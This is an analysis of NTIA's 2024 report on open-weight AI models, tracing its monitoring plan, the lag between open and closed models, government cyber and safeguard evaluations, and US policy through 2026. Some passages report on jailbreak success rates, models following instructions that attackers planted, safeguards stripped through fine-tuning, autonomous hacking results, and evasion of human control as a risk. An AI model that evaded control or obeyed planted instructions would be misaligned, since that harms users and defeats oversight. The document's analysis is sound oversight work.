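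The legal uncertainty partly supports NTIA's caution, since the government could defend a restriction in court more easily with evidence of a specific danger than with a parameter count. But it also makes it less certain that the government could restrict models later. If the courts decided that publishing weights was protected speech, the government might be able to restrict far fewer models than NTIA had assumed, however strong the evidence.

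## The monitoring plan and what would trigger restrictions

NTIA advised against restrictions only for the time being, so it also proposed a three-step programme for monitoring models and deciding whether to change the policy. Officials would collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds they had set beforehand, and act if the results justified it.

### Collecting evidence

Most of the evidence about future open models would come from closed ones. The agency defined leading indicators as measures of the risks, benefits and capabilities that open-weight models "will – but do not currently – possess", and its main example was the abilities of existing closed models. It also suggested tracking how quickly open and closed models improve on complex tasks, which would help officials see when an open model was about to match a particular closed one.

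Much of the plan's burden would therefore fall on companies that don't publish their weights. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, and to require audits "where appropriate and where authority exists". In its March 2024 report on AI accountability, the agency had already argued against relying only on companies' assessments of their own systems. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models.

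The government had already begun this work. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, planned to test leading models before and after release. Biden's order also provided for developers of certain dual-use foundation models to give the government their red-team test results.

NTIA recommended that the government decide which dual-use foundation models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights, and make the results public as far as possible. This is the closest the plan comes to a condition on release. But the agency didn't propose a pass mark or explain what should happen to a model that did badly, so a developer could apparently still publish the weights after bad results.

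The government would also do its own research and support outside research with grants and computing time. The agency wanted this work to cover privacy, law and how AI affects people's behavior, as well as the technology itself.

All this evidence would feed a portfolio of risks, a list of things that might go wrong with future open models, "including unlikely risks". Each entry would have three parts:

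- one or more leading indicators;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk.

Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings or a model's tendency to invent facts. Others would be social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can get physical materials that AI could help them turn into a threat.

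Including unlikely risks was sensible, because the agency had set at least one aside. Evasion of human control is among the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but NTIA called it "as-yet speculative" in an endnote to the 2024 report, reasoning that AI agents couldn't yet do complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It also noted that open weights could make the problem worse, since users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. An entry in the portfolio would have made officials return to the question as agents improved, but the agency drafted only one sample entry, which concerns weapons.

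The plan is better suited to finding out what models can do than how people use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers often struggle to work out how far an open model has spread or what effect it has had. According to the paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such counts would indicate adoption, but not whether anyone used the models to commit a crime.

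### From a threshold to an action

In its third step, NTIA wrote that the government should consider intervening once risks have crossed the indicators' thresholds "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit".

It isn't clear whether officials would weigh risks against benefits only when they set a threshold or again after it is crossed. If they did so only at the start, crossing the threshold would already mean that the risks were substantially greater than the benefits. The agency seems to have had this in mind when it asked officials to consider the benefits fully "in establishing those thresholds". But it also wanted them to track indicators of benefit where the risk-benefit calculation matters, which suggests that they would weigh everything again. The first approach is quicker, because the hardest argument is over before the dangerous model appears. The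 second is more accurate, since the benefits may have changed by then, but it could lead to months of dispute.

The possible interventions range widely. From the most to the least severe for developers, they are roughly:

- barring a model from public distribution altogether, including through an API;
- barring publication of the weights but letting the public use the model on its developer's or another company's servers;
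- requiring a licence before the release of certain classes of model;
- structured access, with government guidelines on who gets which capabilities and in what form;
- making hosting platforms withhold restricted weights or offer them only in selected cases;
- downstream measures, which leave the weights alone.

The agency thought that "in many cases the most effective risk reduction will happen downstream". It cited *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm often depends on circumstances a model has no information about. A polite email asking someone to log in may be a routine reminder or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it.

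NTIA therefore suggested measures for specific dangers. If a model helps people make dangerous objects, the government could restrict the materials. Email providers could improve their filters against spear-phishing, platforms could moderate abusive content better, and designers could build interfaces that highlight possible misinformation. The agency also suggested limiting access to CBRN datasets, supporting victims and making vulnerable systems more resilient. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) also lists investment in model research and work with international partners on norms.

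Downstream measures work best when attackers need something that somebody else controls. A person who wants a chemical weapon needs a supplier, and the government can regulate suppliers. Hackers have fewer such needs, so defenders mostly have to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and open models are making that harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a study of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. A downstream policy for this danger would have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which takes preparation well before the threshold is crossed.

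### The policymaking runway

The time the government has to prepare for a new capability in open-weight models depends on how long they take to match leading closed models. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". It mattered to the agency because completely removing a capability may be impossible once an open model has it, so a restriction has to come before then.

NTIA had asked the public to estimate the lag, and it quoted the answers in an endnote without choosing between them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 1.5 years by comparing benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated that the lag behind OpenAI's models was six months to a year, based on human ratings, and expected a longer lag for specialised uses that need expert knowledge or data.

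Stability AI, which develops open models, thought the lag between closed and open models was shrinking. By its count, the open model GPT-J took about 28 months to approach the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2 70B took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5 and Falcon-180B took about ten to exceed it. But the starting points for these figures are questionable. GPT-2 is a poor example of a closed model, since OpenAI published its full weights in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. The eight months for Llama 2 run from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Epoch AI's list of models dates a version of GPT-3.5 to March 2022, and counting from then would double the lag to 16 months.

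Meta told the agency that no general estimate of the lag was possible because too many things vary, including developers' business models. EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind GPT-J, also thought the lag was hard to predict, because open models depend mainly on funding, which "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown suggested asking developers directly, but acknowledged that they might not want to answer.

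Better measurements now exist.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are well below most of the 2024 estimates, and lower than the 6 to 12 months that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites from earlier work. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers define catching up.

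Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date, and it averaged four months. Because scores are uncertain, an open model can count as having caught up even if its score is a little lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

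The choice between the two rules matters for Kimi K2.6, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its score has a wide margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3, and under the looser rule a two-point difference may not count.

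Epoch AI thought its estimate might still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and the index doesn't include models that nobody outside the company can test.

NTIA defines the runway as starting when a closed model achieves a capability, which may be months before its release, but researchers usually have to start counting from the release. Published figures therefore understate the runway. Officials can only use the extra months if they know about unreleased models, which is a strong argument for the audits in the first step.

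### The lag in hacking ability

Because the plan treats each risk separately, a measurement of one dangerous ability is more informative than an average across many subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The models first attempted 70 short tasks, with five tries at each. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for experts with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

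The researchers also ran the models on simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model when it was released. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but V4-Pro only on the first.

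AISI considered the simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence over a long task. It also hadn't tried hard to get the best out of the open models, so their real abilities are probably slightly better than the results suggest. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

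Epoch AI's cyber figure from October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range. Since the two groups used different tests, the newer figure is poor evidence that the lag has grown again. Judging by both figures, open models appear to be roughly half a year behind in cyber, give or take a couple of months.

NTIA's report came nine months after Biden's order. If open models trailed closed ones by 18 months, as the Center for AI Policy estimated, officials could notice a dangerous closed model, order a study of the same length, and still have nine months to act on it. With a six-month lag, the open model would arrive before the study was finished. So the plan can work only if officials settle the thresholds and responses before the closed model appears.

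### A worked example with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks models by how dangerous their abilities are. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber security, its first model at that level. OpenAI says that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without needing human direction at every stage.

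Suppose the government had a portfolio entry for automated hacking, with this announcement as the threshold. With a lag of four to seven months from 1 September 2026, a comparable open-weight model would appear between the start of January and the start of April 2027. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months would narrow that to March 2027.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the starting date is the easiest to question. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company had concluded by 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Counting from then moves the window to between early December and early March. But the lag figures run from one release to another, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives Astra's release date as 3 September. Counting from that date barely changes the estimate. Another company's model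 might also have reached a similar level earlier, in which case the count should start before any of these dates.

A more important assumption is that the lag stays the same after a large jump in ability. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Astra is newer than both. If those jumps came from methods or computing power that open developers lack, the lag could grow.

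The first evidence is mixed. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. A wide margin in scores could still mean a lag of only a few months if closed models improved very quickly in that time, but it does show that open developers hadn't caught up immediately.

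It is also doubtful that AISI's tests measure the ability OpenAI had in mind. The Critical level concerns well-protected systems, but AISI's simulated networks don't have active defenders or defensive software. OpenAI's description also emphasises working without human guidance, which is closer to the simulations, where the lag was almost seven months, than to the short tasks. That makes the later part of the window more likely than January. However, Astra may be well above the minimum for the Critical level, in which case a somewhat weaker open model would be enough to reach it, making an earlier date more likely.

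Finally, somebody has to build such a model and choose to publish it. The open models that did best in these tests came from Z.AI and Moonshot, Chinese companies beyond the reach of an American ban on publishing weights. If one of them is the first to publish a model at this level, the lag mostly gives the government time for defence. AISI interpreted the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them with a model that has no working safeguards.

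### The grid in the appendix

In an appendix, NTIA worked through one example of how officials might get from evidence to a decision. It considered the risk that AI models increase the number of people able to make a weapon, and so the chance that someone inside the United States makes and uses one. The agency used the example to illustrate "how the decision-making process might work", not to propose particular thresholds or measures.

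The example has two indicators. One is how much specialised education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how easily that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Evaluators would start by red-teaming the best open and closed models, and experts would judge how much help the models gave and what equipment the work required. Different weapons might need separate versions of the indicators.

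The two indicators form a grid of 16 cells, and each cell contains one or more numbered options:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: limit access to certain classes of models, whether open or closed;
- 2: limit access to particular materials;
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
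|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or Internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NTIA gives one cell of its table as an example. If a language model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the relevant cell is in the second row under "Master's degree". It contains options 1 and 2, so the government should consider restricting either certain classes of models or certain materials. The responsible agency could still recommend neither.

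The example gives a concrete picture of the choice between restricting models and acting downstream. If the materials are already heavily regulated and an amateur could still make the weapon, the grid lists only restrictions on models, presumably because the government can do little more about the materials. The grid never lists restrictions on models if only people with doctorates could make the weapon.

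Option 1, restricting models, appears in 11 of the 16 cells in the grid and is the only option in two of them, even though the report recommends against restrictions. In the bottom row, the difference between a master's and a bachelor's degree changes the answer from doing nothing to restricting models, so evaluators would need precise measurements of something that is hard to measure at all.

Option 1 covers both open and closed models, and no option restricts open weights alone. This is consistent with the agency's warning that the risks of both kinds need managing, but it doesn't suit a test designed to isolate the risk that open weights add. If an open and a closed model give a novice the same help, the marginal risk is zero under NTIA's first condition, yet the grid could still lead officials to restrict both. If the closed model's safeguards worked and the open model's didn't, the obvious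 response would be to restrict only the open one, but the grid has no option for that. Option 3 controls only the fine-tuning of closed models, so it wouldn't stop a person from fine-tuning an open model at home.

A bigger problem is that the grid measures how much education a person needs when using the model, not how much the model reduces that need. Suppose anyone with a master's degree could already make weapon A from textbooks, while weapon B required a doctorate. If a new model lets people with master's degrees make either one, both weapons fall in the same column, even though the model lowered the requirement only for weapon B.

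The accompanying text is better, since the agency asked experts to consider the "additional assistance" a model provides. But the grid has nowhere to record their findings. To include them, officials could record the level of education a person needs for each weapon in four cases: without AI, with the best closed model, with the best open model already released, and with the new model. The differences between these levels would correspond to the comparisons in NTIA's definition of marginal risk.

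Though cruder, the grid has an advantage over a test of what each new release adds, which can miss a series of small increases. The grid would catch them, because a model that enables amateurs to make a weapon falls in the amateur column whatever earlier models could do. It would give officials an absolute limit, which the rest of the report lacks, to use alongside the marginal test.

The agency described the danger partly as smaller teams and lower coordination costs, but neither indicator in the grid measures these. The grid also leaves out benefits, so officials couldn't use it alone to decide whether the risks "substantially outweigh" them.

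### What NTIA left undecided

A working version of the plan would need numerical thresholds, and the agency didn't propose any. Even the sample entry has broad categories for its rows and columns. Evaluators would have to decide how many amateurs out of a hundred must succeed, and at which stages of the work, before concluding that a model enables amateurs. The agency suggested no indicator values for cyber attacks, disinformation or the other risks.

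The report didn't name a responsible agency either. The appendix refers only to the agency "responsible for managing the risk scenario", and adds that several agencies already monitor AI-related risks in their own fields and deserve deference there. Deferring to them makes use of their expertise but can make decisions harder. When a cell contains options 1 and 2, one agency might control the materials and another the models, and each could prefer that the other acted.

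The grid also adds to the doubts about legal authority, which NTIA left largely unexamined. Export law might cover publishing weights that foreigners can download, but it's a less obvious basis for limiting what an American company sells to American customers, which option 1 could also require. Congress might have to pass a new law, which could easily take more than six months.

The agency also set no deadlines for building the portfolio or reviewing the thresholds. Biden's 270-day limit applied only to the report.

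OpenAI's framework also defines its Critical level in words, without a number. But it is clear who makes the decision, and a model at that level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The framework is no substitute for a public threshold, because OpenAI judges its own models and can rewrite the rules whenever it likes. Still, OpenAI had rules to apply when Astra's test results came in, whereas NTIA's plan would have given officials a reason to start discussing what to do.

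## What the government did with the recommendations

NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights, but to build the capacity to detect when restrictions might become necessary. The government followed the advice against restrictions under Biden and then under President Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025, but it did far less about monitoring. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting system for AI developers but hadn't finished it when Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Since then, the department's published tests of open models have mostly compared Chinese models with American ones.

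### The reporting rule

On 11 September 2024, six weeks after NTIA's report came out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers report regularly on their most powerful models. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), American companies would have to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months, and so would anyone with a very large computing cluster. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

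The questions would cover the company's training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and what its red-team tests had found. BIS mentioned tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to get, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

This would have given officials many of the leading indicators NTIA wanted. It covered closed models, and because companies would have to report planned training runs, officials could start preparing before a model had any abilities to measure. NTIA's fear that reporting duties would burden small companies hardly applied. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed its thresholds, all of them rich, and that the new questions would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

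The draft was less useful for studying open models. BIS noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10²⁶ operations. Developers wouldn't have to say whether they meant to publish the weights, although BIS could add questions. Their answers would also be confidential, whereas NTIA wanted the government to publish test results as far as possible. These gaps matter less if the purpose is to spot a dangerous ability in a closed model before open models acquire it.

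BIS had already sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to the developers it knew of, so the government collected this kind of information at least once. But in mid-November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalised. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

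BIS had based the rule on both the order and the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. The Act didn't depend on the order, so a later president could ask for similar reports, but BIS no longer had an instruction to collect them.

Biden's order had only required the Commerce Department to write the report, so revoking the order didn't cancel any duty to follow NTIA's recommendations. The report was advice to Biden, who left office in January 2025.

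### An export rule for closed weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that controlled the weights of some closed models but no open ones. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on weights "for certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" and changes to the controls on advanced chips. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, confirms that the rule did not control weights that are freely available to the public.

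Open models also determined which closed models the rule covered. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. For example, if the most advanced open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, while one that took 3 × 10²⁶ would be covered. If somebody then released an open model that had taken 4 × 10²⁶, both closed models would be exempt.

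This is close to NTIA's comparison in reverse. NTIA asked what an open model adds to the closed and open models that already exist. BIS in effect asked whether a closed model was still ahead of the open ones, since there is little point in guarding weights if foreign buyers can download something as good. The moving threshold kept the rule from becoming obsolete, but it also meant every advance in open models would loosen the controls on closed ones. The rule did not provide for anyone to check whether the open release was itself dangerous.

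Counting operations was also as crude a way to compare models as counting parameters. BIS would still have controlled a closed model even if a better-designed open model outperformed it.

Developers unsure about a model could consult technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify it. Officials would therefore have had a legal reason to track the best open models.

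Before the main requirements of the AI diffusion rule were due to apply on 15 May 2025, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Trump's AI Action Plan and the new testing centre

The Trump administration stated its position in America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. The plan endorsed open weights for many of the reasons NTIA had given, including independence for start-ups, privacy for businesses and access for academics. It also described open models as strategically valuable because they might become global standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and called for the government to create a supportive environment. It assigned NTIA to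 bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The two administrations gave similar answers to the question Biden had asked. But NTIA advised against restrictions "at this time" and described a process for reconsidering, while the Action Plan's section on open models had no such process.

By then the government had also changed the US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of the testing. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department told CAISI to look for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in "adversaries' AI systems" and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

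The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers to national security. It limits these tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, which uses the name the centre received in 2026. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but NTIA wanted officials to track unlikely risks too.

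### What CAISI has measured

The Action Plan directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so this work also made CAISI the main federal tester of open models.

| Open-weight models | Results published | Tests | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
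| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Level with an American model from December 2025, and in cyber with one from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK's AISI) | July 2026 | 2 cyber tests | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

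The first of these evaluations also had a political purpose. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NTIA had worried about what foreign governments could do with American weights, while Lutnick was concerned that Chinese weights could harm the Americans who used them. CAISI found, for example, that assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted.

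In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) came much closer to NTIA's idea of a policymaking runway, the time open models take to match closed ones. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

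CAISI fitted capability scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By these scores, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

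DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public. An official who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought there was six months less time to prepare.

But CAISI compared American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons give nearly the same result as long as the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are open. The results would differ if an American company published the strongest open model, because CAISI's chart would count it as American, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. The eight-month figure is also an average over five fields, including mathematics, whereas NTIA wanted officials to track each risk separately.

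CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is better on this point because it charts cyber abilities separately. Overall, GLM-5.2 resembled a model released six months earlier, but in cyber it resembled one released only four months earlier. An average would not have shown this shorter lag in one of the fields where misuse is most worrying.

### What a release adds

The evaluations don't estimate how much each new open model adds to the models people can already download, which is the comparison NTIA thought most relevant to restrictions. Some of the published scores allow a rough estimate. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was already public, and the older DeepSeek models for comparison, and two of the tests involved hacking.

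| Hacking test | Best older open model tested | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 42.2% (gpt-oss) | 50.5% | 66.7% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Cybench | 49.5% (gpt-oss) | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |

On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking added about 8 percentage points to what open models could already do. It added nothing on Cybench, where gpt-oss scored higher. Blocking its release might therefore have limited the capability measured by CVE-Bench, but would have made little difference to the capability measured by Cybench. Both benchmarks are exercises, and nobody measured whether a real attacker would have done better with Kimi K2 Thinking than with gpt-oss. None of CAISI's evaluations is an experiment on people, so none measures uplift as NTIA used the word.

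CAISI has also tested safeguards. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

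When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the closed models with the protections that ordinary customers face, which is a fair way to find out what those customers can get. But it did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, so it described its results as a lower bound. The tests therefore left out the main kind of misuse that sets open weights apart. The biology test also scored how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so a high score might come from a model that confidently gives bad advice.

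The test of Kimi K3 came closest to what NTIA had recommended. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the UK and US governments had results while the weights were still private.

On the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended systems without help. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running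 arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks before. Still, the results were specific and early, and a government could have acted on them. But American officials had no authority over Moonshot and had not published a level of hacking ability at which they would consider acting.

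### Federal policy in 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that provided for the government to test powerful models before their release. Ramkumar (2026) described the resulting framework in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, relying on people familiar with it. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing, and American open models would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

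The exact terms are hard to check because the White House finished the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Part of the framework is similar to NTIA's plan to use closed models as early warnings, and this is the best argument for the exemption. If open models always trail closed ones, the government will already have seen any ability an open model has in a closed model.

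But NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models to test before their developers published the weights, and the framework drops that step. The exemption for open models is backwards in one respect, because developers can't recall published weights, which makes testing before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind, but it would do much more if one of them were a leading model or a specialised one with no closed equivalent. The framework's focus on hacking could leave out a biological model even if it were closed.

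Chinese open models are a separate problem for the administration, because American companies increasingly use them. In November 2026, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a proposal to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer service assistant runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing new restrictions.

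Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology by training on the outputs of American models. Two Republican House committee chairs had also begun investigating companies that use Chinese models. But according to Reuters, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

In NTIA's terms, a disclosure rule is a downstream measure. It would be poorly suited to the dangers NTIA studied, since criminals won't disclose on a website which model they used. However, it might produce useful figures on how widely companies have adopted open models, which NTIA had suggested tracking.

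The federal government has so far supported American open models mostly through encouragement. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute think tank, criticizes American releases as "voluntary and one-off occurrences". It suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they regularly publish capable open models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Current policy does not tie publication to a safety test.

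### The state of the testing centre

The government's ability to do any of this testing is in doubt. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the annual budget of CAISI, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

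The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The claim that it stopped publishing seems only partly true, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in mid-August, and newer guidance on handling incidents when companies train and test AI systems. Since the centre was renamed CAISI in 2025, all the listed evaluations of particular models have concerned Chinese developers. Earlier entries include two joint pre-release tests with the UK. The public therefore has more federal test results for Chinese open models than for the closed American models that NTIA wanted to use as early warnings.

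NTIA had asked for technical, legal, social-science and policy expertise across the government, and the centre supplies some of the technical expertise. Some people told Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the White House might bring it more money and influence. But the move would also make it easier for politicians to suppress an inconvenient result.

### Whether any trigger exists

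NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) originally called for "risk portfolios, indicators, and thresholds". No federal agency appears to have set up such a portfolio. None of the 2024 and 2025 rules, CAISI's published evaluations, or the press accounts of the 2026 framework connect a particular danger from open weights to a measurement, a threshold and a response. An agency might keep a portfolio in secret, but then developers couldn't prepare for it and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had followed it.

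Several thresholds have existed for other purposes, but none would have led officials to consider restricting an open model. The reporting rule would have required paperwork at 10²⁶ operations. The export rule would have used the best published model to set the point at which BIS controlled closed weights. The 2026 framework uses hacking benchmarks to decide which closed models to test.

The 2026 threshold also has a flaw that would matter if the government extended it to open weights. "State of the art" describes a model's rank among its competitors, not how much damage it can do. As models improve, one slightly behind the leaders could be far more dangerous than any 2024 model and still not meet the threshold.

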